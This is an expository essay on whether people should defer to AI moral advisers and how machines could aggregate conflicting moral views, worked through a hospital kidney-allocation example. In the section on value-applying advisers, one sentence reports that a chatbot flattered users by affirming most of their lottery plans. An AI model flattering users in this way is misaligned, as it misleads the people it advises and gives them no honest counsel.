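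Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women. McGrath grants that this counts somewhat in favour of their utilitarianism, though one would have to compare the record of rival schools. Again, we are judging these views by what people believe now. Owen and Nadia both think Mill was right about women, so they could agree on this evidence, but it does little to settle how much weight waiting time should get.

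Rodríguez-López and Rueda also suggest looking at how people fare after they take the advice. This might work for a man who asks how to treat his estranged son, if most people who followed similar advice were later on better terms with their families. It doesn't work for choosing the weight w, because A lives longer with one weight and B with the other, and deciding which result is better already requires a view about w.

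Howell's more general reply is that people demand too much here. Hardly anyone checks a scientist's record, and if we had to verify every source before believing it, we would know nothing. Both points are right, but someone has checked the scientists, and planes built on their work fly, whereas a chain of recommendations for a moral adviser ends in more moral judgements. Ruth may be entitled to trust the machine at first, as she would trust a stranger's directions. She loses that entitlement when she learns that an equally impressive machine recommends 3. Sliwa, who defends moral advice, agrees about such cases. If distinguished experts are split over whether your painting is a Monet, you can't settle it by believing one of them, and she thinks the same holds for Eleanor and meat.

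Ruth also can't settle the question by asking five chatbots. Agreement among five doctors who examined a patient separately would be good evidence, but language models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

The case for deferring to a machine is strongest when a moral question depends on facts, when the person asking has a stake in the answer, or when the person and the machine apply the same norm and the machine has had more practice. It is weakest when people disagree about how much weight a basic moral consideration deserves. Even then, a different answer from the machine can be a reason to think again, though that falls well short of a reason to adopt its answer.

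### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

A human adviser would face all of these difficulties. Some objections apply only to machines, or mainly to them.

One objection to deferring to a machine is that machines don't act for moral reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this objection to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, and argue that there is something wrong with sending him even if he shoots only legitimate targets. A machine has no bad motives, but they think it can't have good ones either.

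That objection has less force against machines that inform than against machines that act. Howell describes two people who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells it because lying is wrong. Sally acts for the right reason wherever she learned it, and she could have learned it from a machine. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

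Motives matter indirectly. A friend who cares about getting it right will usually take more trouble, and Landes and colleagues, who ran the laptop experiments, argue that language models have no concern for truth. They point out that this is a problem only for people who defer, since someone who weighs the machine's reasons for herself can still learn from it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more awkward problem for deference, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint of its own. Ruth can hardly defer to the machine's view if that view changes from one day to the next.

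As far as anyone knows, machines also don't feel, and survey respondents who reject them often see them as unfeeling. Perhaps someone who has never dreaded anything can't judge how much six years of waiting matters. Philosophers raise a version of this worry with the case of Urkel. The reply is that a machine can learn from the testimony of millions of people who do feel, much as a colour-blind person can learn from others which tomatoes are ripe. Feelings can also mislead, for example when a surgeon has grown fond of one patient.

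McGrath's examples of moral progress support both sides. Bentham reached his view of animals by applying an abstract principle, which a machine might do. But she thinks American opinion about same-sex couples changed in the 1990s largely because well-liked people came out as gay. A machine that learned its morality in 1985 would have had the arguments but not the affection for these people. Despite its calm, it would then have fallen behind the public as public opinion improved.

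Another objection is that a machine can't be held accountable for its mistakes. An ethics consultant who gives bad advice can lose her job, which gives her a reason to be careful. But a textbook can't be held accountable either, and people reasonably believe textbooks, partly because authors and publishers have reputations to lose. The law or the market could put the company behind a model in the same position. Ruth also remains accountable for her own vote. Sliwa describes a woman who always asks her mother what to do and blames her mother when it goes wrong, and says the woman isn't really seeking moral advice. The delegation experiments suggest that people may fall into the same habit with machines.

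The last objection is that deferring to a machine for years could weaken Ruth's own moral skill. Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral skill needs practice, and that people who hand over moral problems to technology may lose it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) apply this worry to artificial advisers, citing evidence that people who always use GPS get worse at finding their way. A driver can accept that loss, because reading maps is only useful for getting somewhere. But Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, and that people who could not act justly without a device would be diminished even if the device never failed.

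Advice can also build skill. Sliwa's trainee gets better at reading X-rays by asking a supervisor about the doubtful ones, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention that professional Go players improved after watching how AI plays. Whether advice builds or erodes skill probably depends on whether people try the problem first and then compare answers. There is little direct evidence about moral skill, which is very different from navigation or Go. Still, the objection deserves more weight than the other three, because checking a moral adviser requires moral judgement, and a committee that had deferred for twenty years would be unable to notice that the machine had gone wrong.

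### An adviser with your values, or one that asks questions

Philosophers have proposed artificial moral advisers meant to avoid some of these problems. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Their adviser has those qualities but works from the user's own principles and values. They expect it to help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person has adjusted their principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit each other.

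In Howell's terms, users of a machine that applies their own values defer derivatively. This makes the identification problem much less serious, since Nadia needs to know only whether the machine has applied her values correctly, and she can look at its working. The machine also suits someone who is biased or tired. Its weakness is that it reproduces whatever is wrong with the user's values, so it would help a bigot apply bigoted values more consistently.

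A real product might also end up flattering its users, since ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed most people's plans for their lottery money. It should be possible to tell flattery from faithful advice, because an adviser that faithfully applied Nadia's values would sometimes tell her she was breaking them.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed a machine that helps users through dialogue but leaves the decision to them. It might ask Nadia what she means by need, whether she has checked the survival figures, and whether she would still choose 3 if the patient who had waited longest were 80. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argued that AI would do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also favour this design,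 because users who see a moral point for themselves still grasp it when the machine is switched off.

A machine that only asks questions gives Nadia no verdict to take on trust, and bad questions do less damage than bad answers. But someone chooses the questions, and an assistant that asked Nadia about the years of life lost under her weighting, but never asked Owen about the patients who wait longest, would steer them both while appearing neutral. Answering questions also takes effort. People who take a moral question to a chatbot mostly want a verdict, and a user who asks whether her manager was unfair may not sit through ten questions about what she means by fairness.

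An adviser that applies each user's values would recommend a weight of 3 to Nadia and 1 to Owen. It might narrow the gap a little, if Nadia's other judgements fit a weight of 2.5. It might equally widen the gap, and both of them would leave more confident because each would have an assistant to supply arguments. The Socratic machine has a better chance of bringing them together, because it can question their values as well as how they apply them. But if they disagree about how much waiting matters in itself, even good questions may only make that disagreement clearer to them.

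Neither machine could determine which weight the hospital should use. Nadia and Owen might both reason better by using one, but the committee would still need a way to turn their two answers into one.

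## How could a machine decide for people who disagree?

Owen wants a weight of 1 on waiting time and Nadia wants 3, but the hospital's system can use only one weight. Robinson compares moral disagreement with two easier kinds, then sorts the ways a machine could settle a disagreement like theirs into three families.

Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. A machine that can't check should treat their beliefs as evidence, and might estimate a 50% chance that the cinema is open. Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, so a machine planning their trip should look for a fair compromise. Owen and Nadia's disagreement doesn't fit neatly into either case. One of them may be right about the weight, but nobody can check, so it isn't obvious whether the machine should look for the truth or a compromise. It could also ignore their views and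 apply a moral theory.

| Family | What the machine does with the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Mostly ignores it and applies a theory or principles | Protect whoever would be worst off |
| Compromise | Feeds it into a procedure for reaching a fair decision | Hold a vote |
| Epistemic | Treats it as evidence about what is right | Weight each theory by its probability |

### Applying a moral theory

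In the crudest approach, designers build in the moral theory they believe. That works perfectly if they are right, but Robinson found hardly anyone who recommends it. Designers could instead look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. But everyone on the committee may believe that patients have equal rights and still disagree about what to do.

Another option is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. The philosopher Derek Leben used this idea in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Like Rawls, he assumed that self-interested people in that position would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. When a crash is unavoidable, the algorithm estimates each person's chance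 of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. The table shows an imaginary case with one passenger and three pedestrians.

| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve into a wall | 30% | 90% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Stay on course | 95% | 40% | 40% | 1.85 |

Maximin keeps the car on course, because the lowest chance of survival is then 40% rather than 30%. A utilitarian would swerve, because fewer people would probably die. The case also casts doubt on Leben's assumption. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 75% chance of surviving if the car swerved and about 54% if it didn't, so self-interest seems to favour swerving. Robinson argues more generally that people can disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil, and about how much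 that choice should matter. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) rejects Leben's answer altogether.

The rule is even harder to apply to the kidney. If neither A nor B can survive without a transplant, the lowest chance of survival is zero whoever gets the kidney, so maximin produces a tie. The hospital could define "worst off" differently, but Owen might say A is worst off because A would die young, while Nadia might say B is because B has waited longest.

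### Learning what people think and holding a vote

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that engineers should solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures directly, without simulating the moral psychology that evolved to solve it. Compromise proposals start from people's actual judgements instead. The best-known one comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, and has four steps:

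1. People compare pairs of outcomes and say which they prefer.
2. A program learns a model of each person, which gives a weight to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed.
3. The program averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. When the car faces a real dilemma, it scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest.

The averaging happens in advance because there isn't time to run everybody's model when a car is about to crash. The researchers built a working version from about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the website was originally meant only to describe people's preferences, so its visitors probably didn't think of themselves as voters.

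For the committee, this method would average Owen's weight of 1 and Nadia's of 3 to get 2. Patients A and B would then both score 22, and the hospital would have to toss a coin.

With more people and more options, the result can depend on how the votes are counted. Suppose the hospital asks the public to rank three weights, X (1), Y (2) and Z (3).

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
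|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | X | Y | Z |
| 35% | Z | Y | X |
| 25% | Y | Z | X |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the hospital adopts X. But Y would beat either rival head to head, since 60% of people prefer it to X and 65% prefer it to Z. X would lose to either Y or Z, and it gets the most first choices only because the 60% who like it least are split between them.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the voting rule hardly matters in their system. They model a voter's score for an option as a typical value plus random variation. If one model describes all of society, the option with the highest typical value wins, or at least ties, under every common voting rule. The proof covers any rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally, and never makes an option lose because a voter ranked it higher.

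But the voting rules agree because the system has already averaged people together, which removes the differences between people that cause the rules to disagree. No single average voter with random variation could produce the hospital's result, in which the option with the fewest first choices beats both of the others.

The researchers compared the system's choices with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two picked the same option in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the models therefore seems to lose little in the Moral Machine data, at least compared with the one voting rule they tested, which gives points for each place in a ranking. But the voters in this comparison were also models, each learned from about 14 choices. In a test with invented voters, models based on 30 choices picked the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and those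 based on 100 choices 92.4%.

The researchers describe the system's decisions as arguably "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that they don't directly equate credible decisions with ethical ones. The researchers admit that their voters may have been poorly informed, and that a car perhaps shouldn't consider gender or profession at all. They think voters were better informed in a related project, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, voted on where donated food should go. Many compared as many as 100 pairs of options, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

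### Weights for a kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, such patients swap donors. A computer searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to choose between the tied sets.

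They first asked 100 people online which patient features an allocation policy should consider, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These features give eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each person judged every pair.

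A statistical model used these choices to give each type of patient a score. It estimates the chance that people will pick one patient over another by dividing the first patient's score by the sum of both scores. For example, a young, healthy light drinker scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people will pick the healthy patient about 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236).

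The scores show how often people prefer one patient to another, but not how strongly, which Noothigattu and colleagues consider the method's main limitation. An old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in remission scored 0.0028, about 1/360 of the top type's score, but survey respondents had not said that one life was worth 360 others. This limitation probably does little harm here, because Freedman and colleagues never used the scores to justify fewer transplants. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results of their simulations hardly changed.

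The priority order made a large difference. Without priorities, the simulated exchange found a kidney for about 62% of patients of every type. With them, the top type got one nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of this difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. For those patients, using the scores only to break ties could still decide whether they get a transplant. The researchers don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and say that patients, donors and medical staff should help set them. Their simulations show who would gain and who would lose, which is useful to know before asking those who would lose whether they would accept the priorities.

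### Treating disagreement as evidence

Epistemic proposals build on work about what one person should do when unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that the standard approach should be to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons that the theory gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, with each theory weighted by its probability of being true:

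Expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + … + pₙ × vₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that theory 1 is true, v₁ is the option's choiceworthiness if that theory is true, and so on for all n theories.

Following the most probable theory would be simpler, but it has the same fault as counting first choices. Suppose Sophie is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a rival theory. She then notices two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%. The rival is now her most probable theory, so she would have to change her decision, even though both versions of utilitarianism still recommend her original choice.

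Following the most probable theory also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. One of her options is extremely wrong if it matters, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a compromise is slightly wrong either way. The compromise seems best, although under either theory another option would be better.

According to Robinson, Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines uncertain about morality in this way. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus suggested a possible source for the probabilities in *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021). They represented a society's moral differences as a small number of classes, each with its own moral preferences, and used these to model an AI's uncertainty.

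Treating the share of people who hold a moral theory as the probability that it is true assumes that public opinion is good evidence about morality. If 40% of people hold a theory, the probability that it is true might be much higher or lower than 40%. Robinson points out that a public vote on physics would produce "folk physics", and a vote on morality might go wrong in the same way. But suppose the hospital uses its survey shares as probabilities anyway, and each group scores the three weights. Z's supporters think it is a grave injustice to make people wait for years and then pass them over, so their scores are much further apart than the other groups' scores.

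| Group | Probability | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's supporters | 40% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Z's supporters | 35% | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Y's supporters | 25% | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 4 | 9.2 | 37 |

Z's total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.25 × 8 = 37, so Z wins easily. The same public has chosen X by first choices, Y by head-to-head votes and Z by expected choiceworthiness. Z would still win if its supporters were only 6% of the public and the other groups kept their relative sizes.

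Dividing the scores of Z's supporters by ten gives 0, 1 and 10. The totals become 4 for X, 6.05 for Y and 5.5 for Z, so Y wins. But Z's supporters still rank Z first, and they still think that moving from Y to Z matters nine times as much as moving from X to Y. Dividing by ten changes only the unit, like measuring a journey in kilometres instead of metres.

Adding one group's units to another's requires an exchange rate between theories, and neither the theories nor the survey results provide one. Whoever sets the rate may therefore decide the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

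MacAskill and colleagues reply that comparisons between theories are often meaningful. For cases where they aren't, the researchers propose statistically rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores vary by the same amount. Y would win in this example. Rescaling stops a group from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, which may make the method more acceptable to the public. But if Z's supporters are right that something terrible is at stake, rescaling also gives their warning too little weight.

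Some people won't give scores at all. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, points out that many moral theories deny that we should always maximise expected value. Someone who thinks B has a right to the next kidney may refuse to put a number on violating that right.

A machine does not need an exchange rate between moral theories if people rank the theories by priority, as in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025). In that paper's example, a utilitarian would steal insulin in an emergency, while an absolute rule favours waiting. The machine follows the higher-ranked theory, and needs another method if the two rank equally. This suits a person who knows which theory comes first, but Owen and Nadia would have to agree on the ranking, which is close to what they already disagree about.

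### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting with rankings needs no exchange rate, because nobody has to say how strongly they prefer Z. But rankings have their own limit. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
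- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always determines the group's.

A consistent ranking that puts X above Y and Y above Z must also put X above Z. Head-to-head voting may not produce such a ranking. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives Condorcet's classic example from 1785. One person ranks the options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and another Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever option the machine chooses, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative.

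Giving points for each place in a ranking avoids these circles but breaks the condition about other options. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example that can be restated with five patients. Half of the voters rank them P, Q, R, S, T, and half rank them S, T, P, Q, R. P gets the most points. If Q and R then leave the list, S gets the most, although nobody has changed their mind about P and S. P would lose the kidney because two patients who weren't going to get it had dropped out. The researchers proved that this can't happen in their system, again because it treats society as one average voter.

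The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets all the conditions. Circles also can't arise when the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The hospital's three weights are like this, which is why Y, the choice of the voter in the middle, beats both of the others. If a policy set weights for waiting, age and survival together, the options wouldn't lie on a single line, so circles could return. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the theorem by using scores instead of rankings, so it needs the exchange rate.

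Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight a machine gives each moral theory should depend on the situation. For example, theories that judge acts by their consequences assume that a machine can predict those consequences accurately, and often it can't. Szabo and Modgil show that adjusting the weights in this way can violate even the weak Pareto principle, the condition about unanimous preferences.

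For example, a consequence-based theory might give option X a score of 3 and option Y a score of 2, while a rule-based theory gives them 10 and 9. Both rank X higher. But X's consequences are easy to predict and Y's aren't, so the machine gives the consequence-based theory a weight of 90% when judging X and only 10% when judging Y. X then averages 3.7 and Y averages 8.3, so the machine picks Y. Szabo and Modgil see the violation as a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They blame aggregation methods that ignore context. Even if they are right, a hospital would find it very hard to justify Y to people who all preferred X.

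### Choices that come before the vote

Baum argues that designers can't avoid making ethical judgements by having a machine follow a vote, because society has no single overall view to discover. The result depends on whose views count, how the machine measures them and how it combines them. Designers have to settle all three in advance, because even a vote on who should vote requires somebody to decide first who can take part.

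The outcome can change a great deal depending on whose views count. About a quarter of the people alive are under 15, and elections normally exclude them. People who aren't born yet can't vote either, though they will live with the results. If a self-driving car learned how fast to drive from its passengers, other people who breathe the air it pollutes would have no say. The kidney exchange study used the views of online workers, few of whom were likely to be waiting for a kidney.

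People's views also depend on how researchers measure them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. Studies of how much people discount the future have found rates from −6%, which means they value the future more than the present, to infinity, which means they don't value it at all. Moral Machine users' choices also conflicted with their slider settings on social status.

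Freedman and colleagues included a feature only if more people wanted it to count than wanted it excluded. In their first survey, 80 answers favored counting age and 10 opposed it, so the researchers overruled the minority before anyone had compared two patients. The survey had also mentioned age as an example, which the researchers admit probably made people more likely to name it.

Combining views raises other problems besides voting rules and exchange rates. If one person thinks pollution above a certain level is never allowed, and another thinks restricting how people drive is never allowed, averaging their views breaks at least one of those absolute rules. People can also exploit the method. If Nadia wants a weight of 3 and knows that the system will average her answer with Owen's 1, she can claim to want 5 and get 3. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice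 Ethics*, Baum warns that people could also manipulate the result by changing who is in the society, through fertility policy or even genocide.

Baum concludes that these choices can matter more than whether the machine uses voting or a fixed theory. Fixed theories involve some of them too, since the designers of a utilitarian machine must still decide whether animals and future people count. He also notes a tension between two reasons for letting people vote. One is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, even if they choose badly. The other is that crowds are wise, but checking this would require an independent standard of good moral decisions, and people disagree about that standard too.

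### Does any family guarantee acceptance?

One of the main reasons to prefer a compromise is that the public has to accept the result. Self-driving cars, for instance, do no good if people refuse to use them. But Robinson argues that no compromise method can guarantee that everyone will accept the result. For example, if the hospital chooses the weight with the most first choices, it adopts the one that 60% of the public ranked last.

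Epistemic methods might do equally well, because they too can give everyone's view the same influence. Robinson also finds no decisive difference in how predictable or safe the two kinds of method are. She considers moral solutions the weakest, because they either impose a contested theory or depend on agreement that may not exist.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three leading ways of giving AI systems values: crowdsourcing judgements, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods sufficiently justifies a controversial answer as a moral belief or makes it politically legitimate.

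### Disagreeing about the rule

People who disagree about a decision may also disagree about how to make it. Robinson gives the example of a seatbelt law, which some people think is morally required because it saves lives and others think violates their freedom. A machine that is unsure who is right could still be certain that a vote is the right way to settle the question. But some of the people affected may object to voting. The machine could then hold a vote about whether to vote, or estimate the probability that voting is the right method, but people can dispute those steps too, and so on without end.

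X wins if the machine counts first choices, Y wins if it uses head-to-head votes, and Z wins if it uses expected choiceworthiness with the original scores. The hospital's public therefore has a practical reason to keep arguing, since anyone who can work out these results will be tempted to think the rule that favors their own group is the fairest.

Robinson argues that because designers can't avoid contentious choices, they should make the ones with the least moral risk, by which she means the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost as a result. This risk depends more on a method's details than on which of the three families it belongs to. For example, it may be riskier to infer people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and combine those views than to build a coherent position from the views of moral philosophers. With better information about what people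 think, combining their views might be safer. She accepts that her proposal doesn't favour any of the three families in general, and that it leaves open how to identify and weigh these risks.

Those open questions restart the regress, because people can also disagree about how to measure moral risk. In the hospital's case, each option is the least risky on some measure. The expected loss in the table is how far each group rates an option below the one it considers best, averaged across the groups.

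| Measure of moral risk | Least risky option |
|---|---|
| Chance of missing the best option | X |
| Expected loss, with the original scores | Z |
| Expected loss, with the scores of Z's supporters divided by ten | Y |

Minimising expected loss always gives the same answer as maximising expected choiceworthiness, because expected loss is a fixed number (41.5 with the original scores) minus expected choiceworthiness. A designer who measures risk this way has therefore already chosen an epistemic solution, and still needs the exchange rate. Robinson acknowledges that someone confident in one version of utilitarianism won't think it safer to make a machine uncertain.

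Minimising moral risk therefore doesn't escape the regress as a general rule, but it is more useful as practical advice, because some choices are riskier than others on any plausible measure. Owen and Nadia could agree that asking patients about waiting is better than guessing from their shopping. They could also agree to review the weight every year, so that a mistake would affect fewer people, or to leave some decisions to humans, as Robinson suggests for nuclear missiles. These precautions make it less dangerous to start from a rule that some people reject. But somebody still has to choose that rule over those people's objections, and nobody gains the right to make that choice just because it is the least risky one.

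## What could give a machine's decision authority over those who think it wrong?

Suppose the committee still adopts a weight of 1, and the hospital's system gives the kidney to patient A. One surgeon agrees with Nadia that the weight should be 3. If she secretly added six years to B's recorded waiting time, B would score 22 to A's 21 and get the kidney. She may be right about the weight. The system's decision has practical authority over her only if she still has a duty to leave the record alone and operate on A.

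The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) reports that most theorists think a legitimate authority gives people reasons to act that don't depend on the content of its directives. The surgeon would have to operate on A because the hospital assigned A the kidney, whether or not A was the right choice. She could still believe that B should have had it, and campaign for a weight of 3. The surgeon must carry out the decision, while B only has to refrain from obstructing it, which is less demanding and probably easier to justify.

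Consent would be the simplest source of both duties. The surgeon agreed to follow the hospital's rules when she took the job, and she can resign. B signed a form to join the waiting list, but the alternative was to go without a transplant. David Hume doubted that people consent to a government by staying in their country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Some agreements made in desperation are still binding, such as an insurance contract signed by someone who badly needed the cover. But if the form never mentioned w, B's signature is poor evidence that B agreed to it.

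### Better results

The philosopher Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis" holds that an authority is justified if people would probably act better on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by deciding for themselves. Raz argued that the directives must be based on those same reasons. They also replace a person's own weighing of those reasons, so the surgeon can't treat the ranking as one more consideration to balance against her instincts.

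An invented example shows why Raz wants an authority's decision to replace a person's own judgment. In 100 hard choices between two patients, the surgeon would pick the right one 70 times and the machine 85 times. They disagree in 25 cases, of which the machine gets 20 right and she gets 5. If she overrules the machine whenever they disagree, she will be right only 70 times. She can beat 85 only if she can tell when she is right, and those 5 cases may feel no different to her from the other 20. Raz makes an exception for clear mistakes, so she could ignore a ranking that put a dead patient first.

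Raz also thought that the ability to coordinate people is a major source of legitimate political authority. If every surgeon altered records to fit her favourite weight, the ranking would soon be meaningless, and patients like B would lose its protection too. The surgeon therefore has a reason to follow a shared weight of 1. But she would have the same reason to follow a shared 2 or 5, so the need for coordination doesn't show that a machine should choose the weight.

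To have that authority, the machine would have to be better than people at choosing weights, and people would have to be able to tell. Placani discusses the second condition, which requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Owen and Nadia can't meet it, because each certified a different machine. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens of a pluralistic society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. *Political Authority and Expertise* adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise.

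Raz accepted that authority could cover some questions and not others. On his account, the machine could have authority over the surgeon on how long each patient would survive, but not on how much waiting should count.

People may not owe a machine obedience even if they would do better by following its decisions. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore one, but the adviser has no standing to demand compliance. Raz replied that people can have a duty to do as an authority directs without owing that duty to the authority.

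Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He is so bad at the job that he will hinder them most by accepting it and following their orders. Obeying therefore serves his own reasons best, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a related objection by Scott Hershovitz, that the test gives no grounds for denying legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. A similar objection would apply to a machine that allocated kidneys very well after someone had installed it without permission.

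### Knowing better and being the boss

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are. But even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from her expertise. Estlund raised the same objection, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan published by Cato Unbound as *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006).

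Estlund thinks a justification for authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race should rule others, but many mistaken views still qualify. Even if the pope knows God's will, that doesn't justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Likewise, a machine that had found the true weight would not have authority over people just because it was right, if they could reasonably doubt that it was.

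Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan has a point about numbers, and Estlund partly agrees, arguing that if fairness were all that mattered, people could toss a coin instead of voting.

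Estlund's own model is a jury. A jailer has a duty not to free a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds the jailer partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials better than chance at finding the truth, and partly because people with very different outlooks can recognize that trials are better than chance. Few people have consented to the courts, but Estlund argues that a procedure can have authority over people if it would have been wrong for them to refuse consent to it.

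A machine could pass part of this test. B would be wrong to reject every way of allocating kidneys, because organs would then go to waste. If anyone could see that the machine predicted survival better than doctors, B might also be wrong to reject its predictions. B would be much less clearly wrong to reject a weight of 1, because B accepts that there must be some weight and has respectable reasons for preferring 3. But B might have a duty to comply with a weight that somebody chose in the right way.

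### Reasons that everyone could accept

Rawls responded to reasonable disagreement by looking for principles that people can share without sharing a whole morality. In an overlapping consensus, people support the same political principles for different reasons. One person may support religious freedom because God wants sincere worship, and another because the state is a poor judge of religion. Public reason is the related requirement that people justify the rules they impose on one another by appealing to common ground, rather than to a religion or moral theory that others may reasonably reject.

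Gabriel (2020) applies this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI, not to identify the true moral theory and build it in. Even people who had found the true theory probably could not persuade everyone else with evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful technology would then impose their values on others, which Gabriel thinks could become a form of domination.

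Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank whose algorithm refuses someone a loan and a customer who rejects the bank's explanation. Explanations would be a mere formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but letting the customer's standards always prevail would allow anyone to veto even a careful and accurate system. Binns proposes that the bank should have to justify its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept, and that the customer's complaint should have to meet the same test. For example, a tenant whose religion landlords used to favour would have no valid objection to an algorithm that stops favouring it.

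In the hospital, then, B can't demand the kidney on religious grounds, and the committee can't defend its weighting by saying that utilitarianism is true. But anyone can see why extra years of life and a long wait should both count. Public reason allows both considerations but doesn't settle how much each should count relative to the other.

Gabriel's leading candidate for shared principles is human rights, an idea with defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He notes that rights against harm, which have wide support, give little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. As the table shows, neither kind of right determines w.

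| Shared principle | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right to life | Killing a visitor for organs | Which of two patients gets the only kidney |
| Right to health care | Keeping poor patients off the list | How to ration when there are too few organs |
| Non-discrimination | Giving points for race or religion | Whether counting years of life discriminates against older people |
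| Transparency | A secret weight | What the published weight should be |

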